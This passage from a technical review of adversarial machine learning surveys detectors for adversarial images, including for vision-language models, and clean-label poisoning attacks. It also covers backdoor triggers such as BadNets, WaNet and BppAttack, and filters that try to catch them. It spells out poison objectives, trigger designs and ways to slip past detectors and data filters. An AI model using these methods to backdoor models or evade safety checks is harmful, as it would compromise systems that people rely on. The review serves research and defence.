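Tramèr blames evaluations that used weak adaptive attacks or none. Most of the papers measured how many examples from a fixed set of attacks the detector caught, and treated the result as if it covered every attack within the perturbation budget.

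### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not prove any of the 12 claims false, because it places no limit on running time. An efficient robust detector could exist even if every robust classifier were too slow to be practical. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, since classifiers seemed to him to be limited by training data rather than computing power. That argument looks a little weaker now that Bartoldson and colleagues have raised robust accuracy by scaling up computation along with data. But they used the extra computation mainly for training, whereas g needs it each time it classifies an image, and nobody has shown that extra computation at that stage would produce such large gains.

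Detection can also be easier than classification, in that a detector can achieve similar robustness against perturbations twice as large. Defences with mathematical guarantees roughly fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier that Tramèr cites was robust on 39% of images at 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector was robust on 37% at 8/255. This is an advantage for systems that can tolerate rejecting some inputs.

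The theorem does not cover some attacks because the measure of their size is not a metric. People usually measure a sticker or patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one patch of twice the size.

The theorem also concerns the worst case for a single image. A detector may still catch attackers who do not know about it or cannot compute its slopes. It may also use information that no single image contains, such as the series of queries that led up to the image.

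### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Even a detector that no attacker tries to evade can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are attacks. Someone who checks every alarm will look at about 111 clean images for each attack they find.

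Catching more attacks hardly helps, since just under 1% of alarms would be real even if the detector missed none. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. If one input in a hundred were an attack, about 48% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

Accuracy figures from test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images can mislead. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though even that false-alarm rate is too high for many uses.

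False alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a further check. *VALD* (2026), a defence for vision-language models, clears most images with a detector that needs little computation and runs more demanding checks only on the rest. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 of the 181 images flagged by both would be attacks. But an adaptive attacker can search for attacks that pass both checks, and any attack that the first detector clears never reaches the second.

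### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now test detectors more often against adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the detector as well, and detectors do much worse against these than against ordinary attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares an image with 70 general descriptions, of animals, vehicles, food and so on, and uses a small trained network to recognise unusual patterns in the similarities. The paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between about 98% and 100% for ordinary attacks but averaged 79% for adaptive ones.

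A detector with an AUC of 79% can still miss more than half of attacks. A second detector from the same researchers, described in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), had almost exactly this AUC under adaptive attack. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 57% of adaptive attacks got through, even though the system also rejected 5.6% of clean images. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

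This is still far better than the results for the older detectors they tested. Attacks aimed directly at four common scores, including the classifier's confidence, got through 97% to 100% of the time on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs of these scores fell below 4%, so the attacked images looked less suspicious than nearly all the clean ones.

The verifier's advantage comes almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks; without that training, 99.8% of them got through. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, with the usual weaknesses. It was less accurate on clean images than the original classifier, and 96% of attacks got through when the perturbations were limited in L2 norm instead of the L∞ norm used in training.

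The result passes Tramèr's check. Subtracting all the error rates leaves about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training already does better, so the claim is believable, but it doesn't advance robust classification.

A detector aimed at M-Attack scored higher, but on an easier test. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a vision-language model's activity into thousands of features. The researchers picked the 256 features that responded more to attacked images than to clean ones, and flagged any image that activated too many of them. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the best version caught between 91% and 100% of M-Attack images. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and each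 test used only 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The threshold also depended on the kind of picture. When the researchers chose the features and threshold on medical images and tested on ordinary photographs, the detector caught every M-Attack image but also flagged about 19% of clean ones.

### Looking at more than one input

A defender can learn more by examining inputs together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, revive statistical testing on a set of images. They argue that maximum mean discrepancy mostly detects a shift in the average representation, whereas attacks often change how spread out the representations are and how they respond to random noise. Their test measures both of these changes. With perturbations of 4/255, it detected attacks almost every time from batches of only ten images while controlling the false alarm rate, and they report that it withstood an adaptive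 attack.

The test flags a batch without identifying the altered images in it, and a benign change in the incoming images can also trigger it. It suits bursts of attacks better than isolated ones. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, a batch of ten would almost never contain more than one altered image, and the smallest share of altered images that Zhou and colleagues tested was one in five.

Detection has a clearer advantage against black-box attackers who have to query the model many times. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) looks for the series of near-identical images these attackers send. Checking only for similarity causes many false alarms, because a security camera also sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's probability for the original class drifts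 over time. It drifts during an attack because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, and they found no such drift in ordinary camera frames.

In tests with five query attacks, Lee and colleagues' system flagged almost every attack query. On average, none of the queries it flagged on CIFAR-10 were innocent, and 6% of those it flagged on ImageNet were. For Blacklight, an earlier system that relies on similarity, the figures were 31% and 42% with its standard settings. Lee and colleagues' system recognised an attack after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while two of the attacks normally need more than 20,000 queries to succeed. The defender can then block the account long before the attacker has a working image.

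Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes the system to find how much random noise will make its queries look unrelated. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, even against the similarity test alone. But they tested only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate on each dataset could still be as high as about 14%.

None of this affects an attacker who prepares an image on surrogate models, as M-Attack does, and submits only the finished version. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used plain PGD on public image encoders in the same way. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six commercial models in tests of misidentifying people and evading content filters.

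## Correctly labelled poison: Poison Frogs and its successors

An attacker can't always alter the input that a model will classify. For example, a retailer who wants a rival's emails marked as spam can't edit those emails, but can send its own emails to people whose mail trains the filter. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed how to make a model misclassify one chosen, unaltered image by adding slightly altered, correctly labelled images to its training data.

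The attacker starts with two images. The target, t, is the picture that the model should get wrong, say a fish. The base image, b, comes from the class that the attacker wants as the answer, say dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's representation of x in its last hidden layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so that a person will label it "dog". β sets the relative weight of the two terms. The attacker needs the network's parameters to compute f but does not need the victim's training data. Access to the parameters is a realistic assumption when the victim adapts a public network.

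Each round of the search first moves the image down the slope of the first term, then pulls every pixel back towards the base image by replacing x with (x + λβb)/(1 + λβ), where λ is the step size. If λβ is 0.25 and the first step has moved a pixel from its base value of 100 to 110, the second returns it to (110 + 25)/1.25 = 108.

### How one poison moves the boundary

Suppose feature space has only two dimensions, and the classifier classifies an image as a dog if its first feature is below 2. The poison lies among the fish but has the label "dog", so training has to tilt the boundary to fit it. The classifier might then classify an image as a dog if its first feature is below 2 plus half its second feature.

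| Image | Features | Label in training | Old boundary | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | dog | dog | dog |
| Dog | (1, 2) | dog | dog | dog |
| Fish | (3, 0) | fish | fish | fish |
| Fish | (4, 1) | fish | fish | fish |
| Poison | (2.9, 3.1) | dog | fish | dog |
| Target fish | (3, 3) | not in the training data | fish | dog |

The line has turned by about 27 degrees. It still classifies the four ordinary images correctly, but the target is now on the wrong side, with the poison.

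### Retraining the last layer, or the whole network

Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on Inception V3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each plus a single poison. They attacked 1,099 different targets, and every attack succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel of the poison to 2 brightness steps.

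This experiment favours the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including one that lay among images of the wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

When Poison Frogs retrained all the layers of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. Retraining hardly moved the final decision boundary, but it changed the earlier layers until the poison frog's features lay among those of other frogs again, while the target aeroplane's features stayed among those of other aeroplanes. A poison of this kind is an adversarial example with its correct label, so training on it works like adversarial training and repairs the flaw that the attacker exploited.

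To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. The network could not easily separate the target from so many varied images that partly resembled it, so training moved the target into the wrong class with them. The attack made the network classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. It succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes, and on 70% when the attacker chose aeroplanes that the network classified with the least confidence.

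Blending makes the poison easier to see. If a pixel has a value of 100 in the base image and 200 in the target, it becomes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 in the blend, 30 brightness steps above the base. Shafahi and colleagues concede that some of their poisoned frog images do not look clean, but argue that a reviewer who doesn't know the target may not recognise what is wrong.

### The two-level problem

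Feature collision, as researchers call this method, is a shortcut. What the attacker really wants is to solve the two-level problem described earlier, but for a single target:

min over δ of L(t, wrong label; θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(clean training data + poison; θ)

To calculate how one pixel of a poison affects the model's output for the target, the attacker would have to trace the pixel's influence through every step of the victim's training, and there can be about 100,000 steps. Even an exact solution might fail, because the victim's starting weights and the order of the training images are random. Feature collision avoids both problems by assuming that f stays fixed, so it works much better when the victim retrains only the last layer.

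Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, kept that assumption but dropped the requirement that each poison collide with the target. Their attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons p₁, …, p_k, so that

f(t) ≈ c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), where no c is negative and they add up to 1

If a linear classifier labels every poison a dog, it must also label the target a dog, because the target's score is a weighted average of the poisons' scores. If "dog" leads by 3 for one poison and by 1 for another, it leads by 2 for a target halfway between them. The poisons can lie far from the target, so they don't have to resemble it. When Zhu and colleagues instead forced collisions on several networks at once, a fish's tail became visible in pictures of hooks.

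The search can stop once the target is just inside the ring of poisons, and on a slightly different network the target may fall outside it. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every c at 1/k, which puts the target at the centre. This also removes the slowest part of the calculation, cutting the time to make ten poisons from 603 minutes to 7. When the poisons were aimed at several photographs of the same object, the attack worked on about half of the new photographs of it.

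Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and approximated it by looking two training steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(training data; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(training data; θ₁)

The attacker then changes the poison in the direction that lowers L(t, wrong label; θ₂). Poisons made with one network at one stage of its training did not work on other networks. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged this direction over 24 networks at different stages, and restarted each network from new random weights when it reached the last stage. Making 500 poisons for a small CIFAR-10 network took about six hours on one graphics processor.

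### Gradient matching

MetaPoison is too slow for large datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that MetaPoison needs as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the training data, and that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. The method introduced in *Witches' Brew* takes under four hours.

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply insert the target with the wrong label, and training on it would push the network's weights in a particular direction. Geiping and colleagues alter other, correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. They minimise

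B(δ) = 1 − cos( ∇L(t, wrong label; θ), Σ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) )

where the slopes are those for the weights θ, and the sum runs over the poisoned images xᵢ + δᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. B is 0 when the two directions are identical.

Suppose a network has two weights, the target's gradient is (3, −1) and the poisons' gradient is (1, 1). The cosine is 0.45, so B is 0.55. A training step of size 0.1 on the poisons lowers the target's loss for the wrong label by about 0.1 × (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0.2, although the target is not in the training data. The two gradients are far from perfectly aligned, but the reductions in loss add up over many such steps.

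The attacker computes B at a single set of weights, taken from an ordinary trained network, and hopes that the gradients stay aligned as the victim's weights change. Geiping and colleagues checked this during one training run. The alignment stayed positive throughout on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

The search works like PGD, following the slope of B for 250 steps. The attacker repeats it eight times from different random starts and keeps the best set. At each step, the attacker also shifts, crops or flips the poisons at random, because victims usually do this to their training images. This precaution raised the success rate against such a victim from 32.5% to 91%.

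Geiping and colleagues then compared four methods on a ResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by at most 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%, while the objectives from Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs succeeded 4% and 1% of the time. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded on 80% of targets after altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255, though they tested only ten targets. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models on customers' data, they raised the limit to 32/255, and the network mislabelled the target in one of five training runs.

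### How the attacks do under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that published success rates depended heavily on how researchers had set up their tests. They reproduced the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
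|---|---|---|
| As in the original experiments | 92 | 88 |
| Normalised training images with random crops and flips | 42 | 37 |
| Poison limited to 8/255 | 7 | 80 |
| Target flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |
| Victim uses a different network design | 4 | 16 |

The flipped targets matter for attacks on physical objects because a camera rarely takes the same picture twice. Bullseye Polytope partly addresses this by using several photographs of the object.

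Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the attacks under identical conditions, poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their paper gives two different results for some of these tests, and the table shows both.

| Attack | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16 or 22 | 3.5 or 7 | 1.3 |
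| Convex Polytope | 24 or 33 | 4.5 or 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 |

The 26% is an average over three network designs. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet18, the design used to make the poison, but only 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues later prepared the poison on all three designs together, which raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. No method is best in every setting. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch tests and gradient matching in 32%, with 25 trials each.

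The share of poisoned data can also understate how much the attacker needs, because all the poison in these attacks usually comes from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of an average class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most common source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 pictures. But one attacker may be able to control many sources. Carlini and colleagues, as cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), found that someone could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to. That would be roughly 40,000 images, although probably of many different subjects.

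### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and trained eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17% worked on three or fewer.

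Xu and colleagues could often tell easy targets from hard ones without running an attack. They trained clean networks from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the planes that the networks had classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on those classified correctly least often. Some easy cases needed no poison, because a clean network already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label across the ten classes. The method did not reliably predict difficulty on TinyImageNet.

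More poison helped only a little with hard targets. In a test on ten of them, increasing the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% raised the success rate from 64% to 73%. Xu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report results for the hardest targets. Those results are the right measure for an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified. But an attacker with many suitable photographs can pick an easy one, as Shafahi and colleagues did with the aeroplanes, and the higher success rate on easy targets is then the relevant one for a defender.

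### Why inspecting images and labels fails

A reviewer who checks a poisoned picture of a dog sees a dog with the label "dog". The reviewer usually has no original to compare it with, and can't tell from a well-made poison that the attacker's target is a picture of a fish. Testing the finished model doesn't help much either, because the model errs on a single image that the defender has no reason to try.

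Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels. That figure covers a mixture of attacks, some with hidden triggers. Some published "clean" poisons are easier to notice. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a feature-collision image of a cat that is no longer recognisable and a very noisy Convex Polytope image of an aeroplane, made with a perturbation budget of 25.5/255.

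### Filters in feature space

A feature-collision poison labelled "dog" looks like a dog to people, but a clean network places it among the fish in feature space. Deep k-NN, a filter from 2019, uses this mismatch by finding the k training images closest to each image in that space and removing the image if their most common label differs from its own. A centroid filter instead removes the images farthest from their class average.

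Both filters can stop Bullseye Polytope if the defender discards enough data. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when 1% of the data was poisoned, Deep k-NN had to remove 5% of all the data and the centroid filter 10%, so at least four in five of the images Deep k-NN removed were clean. Deep k-NN can also fail if the poisons outnumber the images in the target's true class, because a poison's nearest neighbours are then mostly other poisons with the same label.

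Gradient matching does not try to place the poison near the target, so these filters have little mismatch to detect. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisons in a class of 5,000 images. Of the 500 images the filter removed, 248 were poisons. Removing 500 at random from that class would have caught about 200. They also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single image has much influence. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

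SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a few images that an expert has already checked. In their main CIFAR-10 tests these are two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, measures the cosine similarity between each remaining image and the 22 checked ones. The image's poison score is

Σ over checked poisons of exp(τ · similarity) / Σ over all checked images of exp(τ · similarity)

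and SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to all twenty clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, the score is 0.95 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.27 and the image stays.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other filters. During training, EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. The table shows averages over 20 CIFAR-10 datasets, each with 500 gradient-matching poisons at 16/255 among 50,000 images.

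| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE is by far the most precise. EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisons, which is worse than removing images at random. The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack almost stopped working. Accuracy also fell by nearly 5 points, although removing only 225 images should have made hardly any difference. Something besides the filtering probably differed between the defended and undefended runs, so the number of poisons removed is better evidence here than the drop in attack success.

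The results for Bullseye Polytope, where the victim retrained only the last layer, do not have this problem. At the same budget, SAGE removed about 496 of the 500 poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The main difficulty in using SAGE is finding the first two poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert picking images at random will have to examine about 200 to encounter two, and must then recognise them, which most annotators in the study above failed to do. Han and colleagues suggest that investigations after an incident could supply confirmed examples. The filter also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this might weaken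 the attack. Han and colleagues have not yet tested SAGE against such an attacker.

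## Hidden triggers: from BadNets to invisible backdoors

Poison Frogs and its successors cause an error on one chosen photograph, whereas a backdoor works on any image that carries the attacker's trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first such backdoors into neural networks. They copied some of the MNIST training digits, brightened one or more pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one test, a marked 3 was labelled 4, a marked 4 was labelled 5, and so on. The trained network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of marked digits. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a clean network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a success rate above 99% even when marked digits made up only 10% of the training images.

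### Why ordinary accuracy stays high

The corner of an MNIST image is always dark, so a network can learn to respond to a bright pixel there without changing how it reads ordinary digits. Suppose the attacker wants every marked digit read as a 4, and a network gives a particular 3 a score of 12 for "3" and 2 for "4". If training gives the corner pixel a weight of 15 towards "4", lighting the pixel raises the score for "4" to 17, and the network reads the digit as a 4. When the pixel is dark, its value is 0 and the weight adds nothing. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. In a road-sign network, they found groups of units near the output that were active only when the trigger was present.

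Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, work out what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. For an image x, it gives the attacker's class the probability

[(1 − ρ) · p(x) · c(x) + ρ · q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) · p(x) + ρ · q(x)]

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the training data, p(x) is how common images like x are among clean images, q(x) is how common they are among triggered ones, and c(x) is the probability that a clean classifier would give. For an ordinary image, q(x) is close to 0, so the formula gives c(x) and accuracy doesn't change. Suppose instead that x carries a trigger, ρ is 1% and c(x) is 0. If x is equally common in both groups, the formula gives 1% and the backdoor fails. If x is 1,000 times as common among triggered images, it gives 91%. A trigger therefore has to be rare in ordinary images, but it doesn't have to be visible to people.

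The triggers in *BadNets* were easy to see. On road signs they were images of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and their accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. One of them also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticky note on it. Anyone who looked through the training images would have noticed the triggers and the wrong labels.

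### Making the trigger harder to see

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern into each poisoned image, much as Poison Frogs blends in a copy of the target. The pattern can be much fainter in training than in use. In one test, they blended purple sunglasses into 57 photographs at 20% strength and labelled them all as the same person. A face recognition network trained on these and several hundred thousand ordinary photographs identified more than 90% of faces as that person when the researchers added the sunglasses at full strength. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network or of the other training data. The 57 photographs were a tiny share of the training data, but the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500, so they could easily be a tenth of the pictures labelled as the target person.

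A reviewer may still notice that those photographs show strangers under one person's name. To avoid this, an attacker can put the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. But a network can recognise a correctly labelled dog by its ears and fur, so training does little to teach it an arbitrary trigger as well. Narcissus, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a surrogate network to compute noise that already counts as evidence for the target class. The attacker only has to supply images with this noise, and training on them strengthens the link between the noise and the class.

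WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves pixels slightly, much as the stAdv attack does, but uses the same warp for every image. To create the warp, Nguyen and Tran choose small random shifts at a 4-by-4 grid of points and interpolate smoothly between them. When they simply trained on warped images, the network learned pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp. They therefore gave 10% of the training images the chosen warp and the attacker's label, and gave another 20% a randomly altered warp and the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network assigned the attacker's label to 99.6% of images with the chosen warp and correctly classified 93.6% of images with altered warps. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model.

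They also explained each attack to 40 people and asked them which of 50 road signs were genuine. Half of the signs carried a trigger. In the patch test, people caught 91% of the triggered signs and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. In the warp test, they caught 61% and wrongly flagged 17%. By the signal detection calculation used earlier for M-Attack-V2, the patched signs were about 2.9 standard deviations from the clean ones and the warped signs about 1.2. The warp is much harder to see than a patch, but these observers noticed it more than half the time, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong.

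*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colour levels in an image and hides the loss by dithering, which passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. Suppose the image may contain only multiples of 8, and two neighbouring pixels both have the value 101. Plain rounding turns both into 104. With a simple form of dithering, the first becomes 104, and the software subtracts the extra 3 from the second, leaving 98, which rounds to 96. The pair then averages 100, which is closer to the original 101 than 104 is. A network has trouble learning such a faint trigger, so the attack uses adversarial attacks to generate contrasting examples that teach the network to respond to this exact change but not to similar ones. Like WaNet, BppAttack requires the attacker to control training.

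### Traces in pixels, features and parameters

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether triggers that are hard to see are also hard to find inside a network. They measured ten attacks on 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks across four datasets. The scores below are average percentiles among networks trained on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest trace and 1 is the largest.

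The DFBA attack edits the weights of a trained network, DFST uses an image style as its trigger, and Grond limits how strongly any one part of the network can react. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones in feature space.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Pixels | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
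| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The pixel score combines ten measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack changed pixel values by at most about 5 brightness steps. Narcissus changed them by up to 16 steps in the training images and 48 in the images used for the attack.

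One of the feature measures is the silhouette score, which shows how clearly clean and poisoned images separate. For each image, a is the average distance to images in its own group and b is the average distance to images in the other. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so it is 0.75 if a = 2 and b = 8, and about 0 if the groups overlap. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, BppAttack scored 0.50 and BadNets scored 0.51. The network therefore separates poisoned images from clean ones about as clearly with BppAttack's nearly invisible trigger as with BadNets' bright patch.

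The parameter measures concern channels, the outputs of individual filters. UCLC is an upper limit, calculated from the weights, on how much a channel can magnify a change. TAC measures how much the trigger changes a channel's response. A strong trigger changes responses even in a clean network, so Tajalli and colleagues also propose a combined measure, TUP. They divide TAC in the backdoored network by TAC in a clean one, then multiply by UCLC. If a channel's TAC is 6 in the backdoored network and 2 in the clean one, and its UCLC is 5, its TUP is 3 × 5 = 15. A channel with a high TUP both reacts to the trigger and can strongly affect the output.

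BppAttack and Narcissus have opposite patterns, but the ten attacks together show only a weak trade-off. The average correlation between pixel and parameter measures was −0.24 (95% interval −0.41 to 0.07), so a small change to the image is poor evidence about what has happened inside the network. DFST left large traces in both pixels and features, and Grond's highest score was only 0.42.

Small traces can also mean that the backdoor failed. The averages for Narcissus include two networks on which it succeeded only 14% and 33% of the time. When Tajalli and colleagues left out all networks with success rates below 60%, BppAttack still had the smallest traces in pixels, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in parameters. Less poison can also leave smaller traces. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus had a silhouette score of 0.49 with 5% poison, which made up half of one class. With 0.3% poison the score was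 about 0, although the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

The traces a defender can examine depend on what the defender has. A developer who collects data from the web has the poisoned images, where Narcissus leaves its largest traces. A customer who buys a trained network may never see the training images but can examine the weights, and the faintness of BppAttack's trigger does not hide the attack there. However, most of these measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender lacks. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, and it varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the same attacks from different random starts.

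### Clusters, outliers and reconstructed triggers

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, splits the trained network's representations of training images that share a label into two groups and checks whether the groups are clearly separate. If some of the images labelled "dog" are frogs with a trigger, the network may represent them differently from real dogs, because it relies on the trigger rather than a dog's features to classify them.

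The spectral signatures method, also from 2018, finds the direction in which the representations of one class vary most. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "dog" are poisoned, and their representations lie 10 units from the clean ones in a direction where the clean ones have a variance of 1. Mixing the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in that direction, so the direction stands out. Along it, the poisoned images lie about 9.5 units from the class average, and typical clean images about 1. If the poisoned images lie only 1 unit from the clean ones, they add less than 0.05 to the variance, and the method can hardly detect them.

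Neural Cleanse (2019) reconstructs the trigger without the training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign any clean image to that class. The patch for an ordinary aeroplane class is large and looks a little like an aeroplane, because it has to overwrite whatever the image shows. For a backdoored class, a few pixels may be enough. The method reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small patch.

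WaNet has no patch for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse caught the networks that Nguyen and Tran trained without randomly altered warps, but it missed those trained with them on all four datasets. In a separate test based on spectral signatures, the scores of clean and warped images overlapped completely. Yet WaNet's feature score in the table is a moderate 0.56. One possible explanation is that warped images form separate groups by original class, so no single direction captures them all.

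Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, target the assumption behind clustering more directly. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, then gives some of these the target label and leaves the rest correctly labelled, so the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. The triggers in the training images are also weaker or partial versions of the one the attacker uses later. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Patch had a silhouette score of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for BadNets, and still succeeded 92% of the time. But at the same poisoning rate, it succeeded no more than 3% of the time on each of the other three datasets. Adap-Blend was more reliable, with success rates between 54% and 88%.

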